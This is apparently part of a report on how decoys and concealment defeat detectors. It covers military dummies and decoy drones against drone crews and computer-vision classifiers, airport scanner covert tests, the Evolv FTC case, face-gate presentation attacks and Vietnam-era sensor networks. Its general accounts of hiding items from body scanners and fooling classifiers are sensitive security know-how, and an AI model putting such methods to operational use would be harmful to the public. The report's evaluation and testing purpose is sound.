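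The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in 2023 that it had delivered 250 imitation guns and radars, and the head of Ukraine's air force said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit mock-ups of Patriot air defence systems and fighter aircraft. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* repeats both statements. Neither statement gives the share of dummies that drew fire.

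A dummy can also protect real equipment nearby, because a drone crew that thinks it has found its target may stop searching. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reported that Russian troops had left an imitation launcher in plain view near much better hidden real equipment. Ukrainian crews evidently noticed the trick, since they published it, but any crews that it fooled would have had nothing to publish.

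Most of these cases involve people looking at camera images. They show that cheap imitations can work, but they are weak evidence that a detector without human supervision would also be fooled. It might do worse, because it lacks a person's ability to question why a howitzer has no crew, or better if its developers had trained it on dummies.

### Decoy drones and the cost of shooting them down

Russia sends unarmed drones along with armed ones when it attacks Ukrainian cities. An October 2026 article on the defence website War on the Rocks describes two kinds, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back towards its source, so a small, light drone produces an echo close to that of an armed Shahed. Yuriy Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, estimated in 2025 that about half of the attacking drones were imitations. Suciu applies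 that share only to some attacks.

The physics of the lens is well understood and the decoys clearly exist, but it is much less certain how often Ukrainian crews fire missiles at them. Ihnat said that getting Ukraine to do so was the ideal outcome for Russia, but that does not mean it usually happens.

War on the Rocks puts the price of a decoy drone at under $10,000, a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone at $2,500. In an example attack of 100 drones, half are decoys at $10,000 each and half are armed. The example prices each armed drone at $35,000, Suciu's figure for a Lancet, although the real cost of a Shahed may be quite different. It also assumes that the defender fires one interceptor at each drone and never misses, and that a missile costs $500,000.

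| | Cost to the attacker | Cost to the defender using missiles | Cost to the defender using Stings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 decoys | $500,000 | $25 million | $125,000 |
| 50 armed drones | $1.75 million | $25 million | $125,000 |
| Whole attack | $2.25 million | $50 million | $250,000 |

The defender spends $50 on missiles for every dollar the attacker spends on decoys, but only 25 cents if it uses Stings. Which side gains financially therefore depends almost entirely on the interceptor. For the price of the 50 decoys, the attacker could have bought only 14 more armed drones, which would have drawn about $7 million worth of missiles instead of $25 million.

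Assuming that every Sting hits its target understates the defender's costs. If a Sting hits with probability p, shooting down one decoy costs an average of $2,500/p. At a hit rate of 25%, this equals the decoy's $10,000 price, and at any lower rate the defender would spend more than the attacker. These figures also leave out radars, crews and launchers, some of which the defender would need anyway.

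Ignoring the drones may be even more expensive than shooting at them. If the defender can't tell armed drones from decoys, and half of the drones are armed, an interceptor is worth firing when its price is less than half the damage an armed drone would cause by getting through. The $500,000 missile is therefore worth firing if that damage would exceed $1 million, and the Sting if it would exceed $5,000. This means it can be sensible to fire a missile at a drone that turns out to be a plywood decoy.

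The number of interceptors may matter more than their price. Suppose a defender has 60 missiles against 50 armed drones and 50 decoys. If the defender can't tell them apart, the missiles will on average hit 30 of each, and 20 armed drones will get through. If the defender could recognise the decoys, 50 missiles would stop all the armed drones and ten would be left. A useful test therefore measures how many armed drones the system stops when decoys fly among them, which a detection rate measured with one drone at a time doesn't show.

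On the ground, a decoy may cost far more than the weapon that attacks it. Good inflatable vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000, according to War on the Rocks. That is a bargain if the decoy attracts a Javelin anti-tank missile, for which the US military paid about $217,000 in 2021. But a small attack drone now costs about $400 before the explosive and any special sensor, so even a $10,000 decoy costs 25 times as much. Against such drones, a decoy pays for itself only if it saves something valuable or survives enough hits.

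### Tyres on bombers and stripes on lorries

An army can also obscure the features a weapon uses to recognise a real target. In autumn 2023, after Ukrainian drone attacks on the Engels air base, observers saw car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers. A year later, satellite pictures showed up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at the Olenya base in the Arctic, according to DroneXL (2024).

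The usual explanation is that tyres on a plane's wings confuse weapons that compare camera images with stored pictures of the target, because the tyres would alter the wings' outline and surface. This explanation comes largely from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who spoke about AI and data at a Washington think tank in September 2024. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane."

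TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers U.S. Military Confirms* overstates Moore's remark by treating it as confirmation of Russia's purpose. She called the use of tyres a "classic unclassified example", which suggests that she was illustrating a general problem with computer vision. She gave no miss rate and named no weapon, but her remark makes the explanation credible, since an officer in her position would probably know of relevant tests. Business Insider noted that other observers thought the tyres might be shields, and the tyres could serve both purposes.

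A team could easily test this by photographing the same parked aircraft with and without the tyres, from the heights and angles at which a drone would approach, and comparing how often the detector finds it. They would need to try several arrangements, because a detector that finds the aircraft under ten tyres in a row may miss it under twenty scattered ones.

By the summer of 2026, Russian lorries had also appeared with bold stripes, again reportedly to confuse machine vision. The stripes don't come from a computer search, unlike the patterns in the previous section. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, points out in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that striped lorries are unlikely to appear in the training data, which makes this another case of distribution shift. Developers can add them to the data once they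 have seen a few, as Berliner Zeitung also notes.

Stripes and tyres attract human attention, which is a drawback because the laboratory says people still fly the drones remotely. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, said that AI can help to recognise targets but a human approves each attack. An army that paints stripes on its lorries may therefore hide them from the software but make them more noticeable to the pilot. The stripes would help most in the last seconds of a flight, if jamming cuts the pilot's connection and the drone has to follow the target by itself.

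### Mannequins beside the road

On 8 November 2026, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a 12-second video of what appeared to be Russian decoy gun positions. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported it the same day. Pictures showed mannequins in uniforms and helmets on pickup trucks, next to fake machine guns. The decoys imitated the mobile teams that Russia posts along its supply roads to shoot down drones.

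It is reasonably certain that somebody set up such positions. The channel also reported small shelters and dugouts with mannequins inside, but Berliner Zeitung attributes that report to further tips rather than the video. Many of the news stories about the mannequins rely on this one channel, so there is less evidence than the number of stories suggests.

The mannequins' purpose is unconfirmed, but Exilenova+ suspected that they were meant for drones that recognise targets by themselves. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) gives the same explanation, qualified with "presumably". UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) links the tactic to the Hornet-2, an American drone with machine vision, but relies on Russian military bloggers for its account of the drone's use.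 UNN also states that no reliable data exist on how well the tactic works.

The mannequins may be just as likely intended to fool a human drone pilot as an automated system. GeekWeek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* notes that mannequins had already appeared at the front in 2024. It suggests that they may also make a stretch of road look better defended, waste Ukrainian commanders' time and reveal where an attack comes from, none of which requires the drone to have AI.

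Still, mannequins could plausibly fool a trained detector. The Marines in the DARPA game fooled one by disguising their human shape, and a camera that checks only shape could also mistake a mannequin for a person. A thermal camera might show that the mannequin is cold, unless the Russians heat it, and a few seconds of video would show that it never moves. But soldiers sitting in a vehicle don't move much either, so a detector that rejected everything motionless would miss real gun crews.

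If a human approves each attack, a decoy has to fool both the detector and the human. In a hypothetical case where the software marks 80% of mannequins as soldiers and a pilot approves attacks on 30% of those, 24% of the mannequins would draw an attack. But the pilot would still have to examine the marked mannequins they reject, and might miss a real convoy while doing so.

### What is known about decoys and automated classifiers

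The most ambitious proposal is in the War on the Rocks article, which argues that armies should now try to deceive the whole automated chain that finds, classifies and selects targets, as well as the enemy commander. Its author fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he stands to gain if armies accept the argument. He discloses this interest and writes that "the effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result."

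He did observe people being deceived. In January 2025, he pretended over the radio to be in a trench that Ukrainian troops were due to occupy, because he knew the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person come out of a bunker to check the trench. The false call had revealed that the Russians held the position. This episode has no bearing on whether a neural network would mistake an inflatable tank for a real one.

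His larger example is the Ukrainian Third Army Corps' recapture of the settlement of Nove in September 2026. The operation included false signals and feints, and the corps' commander called deception a key factor. But the corps also struck Russian drone pilots and reported disrupting or suppressing about 20,000 drones, partly by jamming. Even if the commander is right about deception, the outcome doesn't show how much the decoys contributed or whether they fooled software.

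The author expects any advantage over a classifier to be brief, because the enemy will retrain it. After that, he suggests, a decoy that the software rejects might still use up some of its capacity or an analyst's attention. He calls both effects hypotheses, because outsiders can't see how the enemy's classifiers decide. That reasonably explains the lack of battlefield evidence, but an army can still test its own weapons against its own decoys.

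A test of whether dummies fool an automated weapon needs real vehicles, dummies and empty positions, in an order that the weapon's operators don't know. Without the real vehicles, testers couldn't tell whether a weapon that ignored every dummy had distinguished them from real targets or was not working.

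## Body scanners, weapon scanners and face recognition gates

People pass a checkpoint sensor one at a time and at close range, so distance, darkness and weather matter much less than they do at a fence. Detection is harder in other ways, because the checkpoint has to find a knife under a coat or tell a face from a good mask. People defeat it by carrying a forbidden item through or by passing as someone else, and testers try both.

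### How covert tests work

In a covert test, a tester poses as an ordinary passenger and tries to carry a forbidden item through the checkpoint. The staff don't know about the test, because they would search harder if they did. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the checkpoints at US airports. The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), an auditor who doesn't answer to the TSA's managers, orders covert tests of these checkpoints.

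The Washington Times (2015) reported that John Roth, then Inspector General, told Congress that his testers tried to bring simulated explosives and weapons through checkpoints. They also tried to bypass the scanners by entering secured areas through other routes.

When a tester gets an item past the checkpoint, the result is a miss, whatever the reason. This is the right measure for passengers, but it doesn't show whether the scanner or the search failed. Suppose a scanner reacts to 90% of hidden items, but officers find only 5% of those when they search the passenger. The checkpoint catches 4.5% of the items and needs better searches. If the scanner reacted to only 5% and officers found 90% of those, the checkpoint would still catch 4.5%, but it would need a better scanner. Testers can tell the two cases apart by recording whether the machine raised an alarm on each attempt.

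The government classifies the detailed test results, as agencies often do with information about serious weaknesses. The public therefore learns about the tests mainly from leaks and from brief, vague statements by officials.

### The 67 misses in 70 attempts

The best-known leak came on 1 June 2015, when Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 tests. Their sources were officials briefed on the Inspector General's results. If the figure is right, the checkpoints caught three items, or about 4%. Checkpoints that normally catch more than about 11% would be unlikely to do this badly by chance.

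No official seems to have confirmed the figure in public. A week later, The Washington Times still wrote that Roth had "reportedly" found 67 failures. His public statements support the general picture. In *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (Roth, 2016), he called the previous summer's results troubling, both for the screeners and for the TSA's automated target recognition software, which analyses the body scanner's data and marks places for an officer to search.

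The number of rounds the TSA failed is less clear. Kasperowicz (2015), in *Watchdog slams TSA*, reported that the TSA had "once again" failed, in a September round, and that Inspector General Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling". But in 2016 Roth used almost the same words about the previous summer's tests. The press may well have counted one set of tests twice, first when the figure leaked and again when Roth finished his report.

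Accounts of the testers also differ. Fishel and colleagues described "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system, which suggests specialists. According to The Washington Times, Roth said that they were ordinary auditors, which undercut the department's own explanation for the failures. If the testers were specialists who knew the equipment, an amateur might get far fewer than 67 of the 70 items through. If they were auditors without special training, the result is closer to what an amateur could manage, and a trained opponent would have little room to do better.

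Roth told a Senate subcommittee that the tests, at eight airports, had revealed failures in technology, in procedures and by people, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*. Testimony quoted by emptywheel, apparently from the head of the TSA, lists the limits of the equipment, the standards for what it had to detect, officers who had not learned what the equipment could miss, and "procedures that failed to resolve the alarms appropriately". The last item implies that in some tests the machine raised an alarm but the staff let the tester through. The testimony also mentions "cognitive overload" from the many complex procedures officers had to follow. Neither account gives the number of misses due to each cause.

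Techdirt's *TSA* quotes one reply to the tests, that they covered only "a discrete segment" of the agency's defences and that the system as a whole remained effective. The tests did cover only part of the defences, and intelligence work and locked cockpit doors can stop an attack that the checkpoint misses. But these defences don't make the checkpoint any better at finding weapons, and an agency that relies on them should be able to say how well they work.

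*Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the Inspector General carried out eight covert testing audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and June 2016. Another audit in September 2017 again found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, and the details were again secret. Without a published rate for each round, outsiders can't tell whether the checkpoints have improved.

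### A full-body scanner bought on eBay

Researchers who can get hold of a scanner can study it separately from the staff. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014), in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, did this with the Rapiscan Secure 1000, which the TSA used at airports from 2009 to 2013. They bought an unused unit on eBay. The seller had acquired it in 2012 at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe, and it came with manuals and detailed circuit diagrams.

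The Secure 1000 sweeps a narrow X-ray beam over the body for about six seconds and builds a picture from the rays that bounce back. Skin, metal and explosives return different amounts, so hidden objects can stand out. In the procedure that Mowery and colleagues studied, an officer looked at pictures of the passenger's front and back and ordered a manual search if anything seemed odd. The machine raised no alarm itself, so an item could get through either because the picture didn't show it or because the officer didn't notice it.

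Mowery and colleagues tested the scanner against two kinds of attacker. The naive attacker carries a weapon as he would if there were no scanner. The scanner's images showed guns, knives and blocks of explosive carried this way on the front or back of the body. This broadly agreed with Sandia National Laboratories' 1991 test of a prototype, which did not consider attackers who adapt to the machine.

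The adaptive attacker knows how the scanner works, makes test scans, looks at the pictures and tries again. Acting as this attacker, the researchers hid firearms, knives, detonators and a harmless substitute for plastic explosive. All the guns were unloaded and disabled. To avoid exposing anyone to X-rays, the researchers used a model of a human torso for most of the scans, but they scanned one of the lead researchers for the final ones.

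Practice mattered more than Mowery and colleagues had expected. Their first attempts at a new method often showed up in the scanner's image, and they could hide things reliably only after several rounds of refinement. Keeping the design secret had helped the defenders much less. Two physicists had already predicted one of the successful methods from published scans, without access to a machine. Mowery and colleagues conclude that keeping the machine away from attackers might work even if everyone knew how it operated.

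Keeping attackers away from scanners would be hard. At least one more Secure 1000 was for sale on eBay for months after the researchers bought theirs, and staff at every site with a scanner have some access to it. An attacker can also probe a real checkpoint over time, though he risks arrest whenever he guesses wrong. A buyer can therefore learn something about a scanner's security by checking how easily a stranger could buy a used one.

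The study is limited as evidence about airports because the researchers had a single machine, built in about 2006, and the TSA used later versions with different software. They therefore concentrated on weaknesses in the basic design, which they suspected the newer versions shared. They also showed that altered software on the operator's console could remove a weapon from the picture, but this attack needs access to the equipment, and they considered it less practical than hiding the weapon well.

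Before publishing, Mowery and colleagues told the manufacturer and the DHS about their findings. They suggested adding extra scans and a metal detector, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and would lengthen queues. By then the TSA had removed the Secure 1000 from airports because its requirements had changed, but the machines remained in some courthouses and prisons. Airports moved to scanners that use millimetre waves, a form of radio energy, so the same tricks may not work on them. The researchers asked for independent testing of the new scanners too. They did not reject the TSA's claim that body scanners were the best available compromise, since a checkpoint with a flawed scanner may still be better than the alternatives.

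### Evolv and the seven-inch knife

Schools, stadiums and hospitals want to find weapons without airport-style queues. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells them a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and material of objects on a person, and software classifies each object as a weapon or not. A conventional metal detector reacts to any large enough amount of metal. Evolv marketed its software as able to ignore keys and phones, so visitors wouldn't have to empty their pockets.

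In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about its Express scanner. According to the complaint, the company had advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, outperform metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. The scanners were in over 800 schools in 40 states, and schools made up half of the company's business.

The FTC's main example was from October 2022, when the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. If that is the share of people scanned, needless searches at a school with 1,000 pupils would have risen from 250 to 500 every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced another setting meant to find more knives,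 but warned that it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to divert harmless items by hand, for instance with conveyor belts, by which point the product had lost much of its advantage over a metal detector.

The school was evidently in Utica, New York. NBC Chicago reported that the district there cancelled its contract after a stabbing in 2022. In Education Week's slightly different account (2023), the district put metal detectors and bag scanners in the high school but kept Evolv's machines in its elementary and middle schools. The acting superintendent thought the machines might stop someone with a rifle, whereas the usual weapon at a high school is a knife. A staff member had also told him that a police officer, there as a parent, had walked through a scanner with his service weapon without triggering an alert.

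The officer presumably wasn't trying to fool anyone, and nothing in the FTC's account suggests that the student with the knife did more than walk in. These were ordinary detection failures rather than deception. They are more worrying than a successful trick because an attacker can benefit from them without knowing anything about the scanner. To measure how much deception adds, testers would have to carry the same knife through twice, first as a pupil normally would and then in the way they think most likely to avoid detection. Mowery and colleagues made this comparison with the Secure 1000 and found a very large difference.

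The same distinction applies to camera systems. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student, then killed himself. The school had software from the company Omnilert that searches camera footage for guns. It raised no alarm because the gun was never in view of the cameras running it, the company confirmed to Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). A camera can't detect a gun in a pocket, whether or not the owner is trying to evade the camera. Critics of the school's security said a metal detector would probably have found the student's gun.

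### The settlement and the secret test reports

A judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024 without a trial, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the accusations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) reproduces the order, which bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or test results without competent and reliable evidence. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them unless they had first tried the scanner for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or added units more than 45 days after starting to use it. Most of the excluded schools had some chance to see how the scanners performed before committing further.

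Evolv replied that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only old marketing, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. No court ruled on how well the scanner works, but Evolv's claim is hard to reconcile with the FTC's complaint. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that false positives reached 50% at higher settings.

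The complaint also shows how a seemingly independent test can mislead a buyer. Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". Ferguson writes that Evolv allegedly helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* adds that Evolv paid for the work and that the published overall score was 2.84 out of 3.

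IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, obtained findings that were missing from the public version of the test report. The scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for knives. It detected 53% of them overall and never detected some types, although the testers had used one of its highest sensitivity settings. A pupil smuggling in a knife would choose one of the types the scanner misses if they knew which those were.

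More recent tests exist, but the public can't read them. Evolv's page on third-party testing lists a 2025 evaluation by the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, which is part of DHS, and a 2024 evaluation by the National Safe Skies Alliance. Only authorised organisations can request those reports. Evolv shares a third report, which it commissioned itself, with customers who agree to keep it confidential. The company notes that there is no universal standard for weapons detection, so two vendors can both claim good results without having run comparable tests. A school district with access to these reports should check how well the scanner detected each type of weapon, which sensitivity setting was used, and what the false alarm rate was at that setting.

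Baltimore's figures give an idea of daily use. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, Evolv scanners in 27 of the city's high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% set off an alert:

14,000 × 0.30 = 4,200 alerts a day, or about 156 per school

Nearly all the alarms come from laptops, cans and drink containers. If checking a bag takes half a minute, each school spends about 78 minutes of staff time on these checks every morning. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

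School officials in Baltimore take this as a sign that the scanners deter pupils from bringing weapons. They may be right, but the figures would be the same if pupils brought weapons and the scanners missed them, or if hardly anyone had brought weapons before the scanners arrived. Covert tests would help to separate these explanations. If testers carrying dummy weapons set off the scanner nearly every time, and staff then find the weapons, the lack of weapons found on pupils is good evidence that few carry any. The tests have to include the staff, because so many needless alerts every morning may have made them careless.

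False alarms have also ended trials of other products. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off the Wi-AI system after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school was one of several that had agreed to help train the system, so some errors were likely.

### Masks and photographs at face recognition gates

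A face recognition gate at a border compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. In a presentation attack, the traveller shows the camera something other than his bare face, such as a printed photograph, a video on a phone or a silicone mask. An impostor does this to match someone else's passport, while a person on a watchlist does it to avoid matching his own picture. Avoiding a match is easier because he doesn't have to look like anyone in particular.

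The program that compares faces offers little protection against a photograph, because a good photograph of the right person matches very well. Gates therefore need a second check, presentation attack detection, which looks for signs such as the flatness of paper, the glow of a screen or the texture of silicone. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test this check and defines two error rates:

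APCER = attacks of one type accepted as genuine / all attacks of that type

BPCER = genuine users classified as attacks / all genuine users

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack because a combined rate can be low even when the gate often accepts one type. Suppose testers show a gate 200 printed photographs, 200 phone videos and 50 silicone masks, and it accepts 2, 6 and 15 of them. The combined error rate is only about 5%, but the gate accepted 30% of the masks, and an impostor who can afford a mask will not use a photograph. The combined rate also depends on how many attacks of each type the testers included, so a manufacturer could lower it by adding more photographs.

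A stricter setting stops more attacks but turns away more genuine travellers, the same trade-off as with the sensitivity of any other detector. In this example, the gate handles 10,000 travellers a day:

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs accepted | 1% | 0% |
| Phone videos accepted | 3% | 1% |
| Silicone masks accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Genuine travellers refused | 2% | 8% |
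| Genuine travellers refused per day | 200 | 800 |

The gate sends everyone it refuses to an officer. Even at the lenient setting, an officer who meets one masked impostor a month also meets about 6,000 genuine travellers, so the "cry wolf" problem arises here too. Retries also help impostors. A mask with a 30% chance of fooling the gate on each try has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

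Neither rate measures how often a mask gets someone through the gate, because a mask that passes the attack check must also match the passport photograph. If masks pass the attack check in 30% of attempts, and half of those also match, 15% of attempts succeed. Testers should measure this combined rate directly, since a better mask may be more likely to pass both checks.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a comparison of 82 programs from 45 developers, tested on nine types of presentation attack, including attempts at impersonation and evasion. Some programs detected two or three types well, but none detected all nine. NIST tested only software that analyses ordinary pictures and video, so the results don't apply directly to gates with depth or infrared sensors, which should reject a flat photograph much more easily. Both the programs and the masks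 used to fool them have probably improved since then.

Testing a face recognition gate with a fixed set of photographs and masks simulates an attacker who can't practise. Someone who buys the same model of gate, or finds the same software in a phone app, can try masks until one works. Mowery and colleagues used the same kind of trial and error on their scanner. In a more demanding test, a red team would have the gate for several weeks before the scored trials, and the testers would report how long the team took to make a mask that the gate accepts.

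## Sensor fences and the people who watch them

The guard who sees an alarm from a long fence may be sitting kilometres away, unlike the officer at an airport checkpoint, who stands next to the passenger who set off the alarm. A patrol then has to reach the spot before the intruder leaves. Even a perfect sensor doesn't help if the guard takes the alarm for an error, as a South Korean soldier did in 2021 while a North Korean was making his way along the shore.

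Buyers who test a system only as far as the alarm may spend their money in the wrong place. The probability of detection combines the chances that the sensor reacts, that the alarm arrives and that someone judges its cause correctly. A tester also has to include the chance that the guards reach the intruder in time. If these four chances are 95%, 99%, 60% and 70%, the site stops about 40% of intruders. A sensor that reacts to 99% of intruders would raise this only to 41%, while training that brought correct judgements up to 90% would raise it to 59%.

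### Why guards stop answering alarms

Allied radar operators in the Second World War often couldn't tell an enemy aircraft from a bird, according to an article from UNIST, a South Korean university. After their superiors scolded them for raising air raid warnings over birds, they began to mistake real aircraft for birds and gave no warning.

The article explains this with signal detection theory. Each operator has an internal threshold for how strong a signal must be before he reports it. The threshold falls when superiors threaten to punish missed aircraft and rises when they threaten to punish needless warnings. A sensor's sensitivity setting involves the same trade-off, but nobody can read an operator's threshold directly.

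To see how much the threshold matters, suppose harmless events produce signals with an average strength of 0, intruders produce signals with an average strength of 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Guard responds to signals above | Intruders he responds to | Harmless events he responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

The sensor is equally good in every row. For these curves, the threshold c that keeps the average cost of mistakes lowest is

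c = 1 + ½ ln β

where β is the number of harmless events per intruder, multiplied by the cost of a needless response and divided by the cost of a missed intruder. If β is 1, the best threshold is 1 and the guard responds to 84% of intruders. If an opponent makes harmless events ten times as common, β rises to 10 and the best threshold to about 2.15. A guard who adjusts perfectly to the new conditions will then respond to only 44% of intruders. Ignoring more alarms is therefore not always a sign of laziness, and threatening the guards will not remove the cause.

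Real guards also run out of time. The 40-sensor site described earlier could have a nuisance alarm every twelve minutes. If a patrol needs twenty minutes to check each one, it will fall further behind all night, and eventually someone will turn down the sensitivity or stop sending the patrol.

Anyone who can reach the outside of a fence can set off false alarms on purpose and leave before the guards arrive. He risks little, since he hasn't crossed the fence, and he can watch how long the guards take and which way they come. The trick works best when his alarms look like the usual ones. Thirty alarms from one stretch of fence on a dry, windless night should make a guard commander suspicious, and recording alarms by place and weather makes such clusters easier to spot.

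### Igloo White

Between 1967 and 1972, the US military ran a sensor network called Igloo White along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads through the jungle of Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in South Vietnam. The network was what remained of a larger plan for a barrier across Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts that General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, had objected that no fence would be foolproof without men to cover it by fire. The military had no guards to send to the trail in Laos, so it had to use aircraft instead.

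Aircraft dropped most of the roughly 20,000 sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up engines and voices with microphones. The most common type stuck in the ground like a dart and detected vibrations. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so crews had to keep dropping new sensors.

The signals were too weak to reach the computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled over the trail day and night to relay them. Two of the most powerful computers of the time matched each signal to a map of the trail, and analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction from the order in which the sensors reacted. In good circumstances, strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes. They bombed a whole zone because the sensors couldn't locate individual trucks precisely.

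Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, set off the vibration sensors. Analysts could check one type of sensor against another. *Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971* (Shields, 1971) describes such a check on a new engine detector. About 80% of its activations matched those of reliable sensors nearby, while 8% of the results were false alarms from weather and lightning. These results are respectable for a jungle sensor, but they don't show what the bombs hit.

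The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the 1968–69 dry season, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee wrote in 1971 that most officials took about 30% off such figures. They added that the latest season's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took off 75%, a share that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary. The claims for the three seasons add up to 36,000 trucks, which would fall to about 25,000 with the 30% discount and 9,000 with the 75% discount.

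The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. He thought this made the claims worth discussing but didn't prove them. The comparison with the embassy's estimate is not decisive either, because a repaired truck could be counted twice. Nobody has a confirmed total, and the published figures don't separate trucks found by the sensors from those that aircraft found on their own.

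The official history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy, partly because of jungle cover and a lack of information about the trail. North Vietnamese crews were building one or two miles of new road a day, and some routes had no sensors. In 1972, tanks drove the whole length of the trail into South Vietnam undetected. This was bypass on a very large scale, which no test of a sensor beside a known road could have predicted.

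### Urine, cattle and recorded engines

The North Vietnamese certainly knew about the Igloo White sensors and removed some of them. The Air Force played a Senate committee a tape of a work crew chopping down a tree to reach a sensor, then screaming as the tree falls on them. On another recording, a sergeant tells a soldier to fetch a sensor's parachute from a tree because he wants his girlfriend to make a dress from it. Popular accounts often claim that the North Vietnamese also fooled the sensors with bags of urine, herds of cattle and recordings of truck engines.

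The evidence for the tricks themselves is much weaker. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese herded animals along the route and hung buckets of urine from branches, but the article gives no source for either claim. The claim about animals is more believable. If frogs could set off a vibration sensor by accident, a herd on the road certainly could, and it would trigger one sensor after another as a convoy does. But it would move at walking pace, so an analyst who calculated its speed would be more likely to take it for soldiers on foot than for trucks.

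The network included some "people sniffers", which reacted to chemicals in sweat and urine, and a bucket of urine might have fooled those. It would not have affected the microphones and vibration sensors that made up most of the network.

The claim that recorded engine noise was used has the weakest support. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the route, repeats stories of soldiers moving the listening devices or using trucks to try to fool them, but it presents these as hearsay, and neither trick needs a recording. A loudspeaker could have fooled a nearby microphone, but it would not have shaken the ground like a truck, and from one spot it could not have imitated a convoy moving past a string of sensors.

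The disputed truck losses don't show whether the trick worked. Low real losses could mean that the bombs fell on cattle, or that they missed real trucks in the dark. A strike report that matched a North Vietnamese unit's own record of the trick would be better evidence.

### South Korea's border fence

South Korea has a fence along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas. Optical cables on the fence should raise an alarm when a person or animal climbs or cuts it, and a nearby unit on five-minute standby should then go to the spot. In just over a year, people got past the border's defences three times in the sector of one army division, the 22nd.

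The South Korean Joint Chiefs of Staff investigated each crossing and briefed the press. A spokesman declined to give the newspaper Stars and Stripes a transcript of the 2021 briefing, according to *South Korean military report faults border guards for overlooking North Korean defector* (Ditzler and Chang, 2021). The public therefore knows the findings mainly through journalists, whose accounts differ in places.

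#### November 2020: a silent sensor

On 3 November 2020, a former gymnast who weighed about 50 kilograms climbed over the fence from the north without setting off an alarm. Investigators found a loose screw in a part called the "upper detection trigger" and presumed that it caused the failure, according to the military reporter Yang in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate*. There was no sign of tampering with the screws, according to The New York Times' *Loose Screws Help Defector Give Korean Guards the Slip* (2020).

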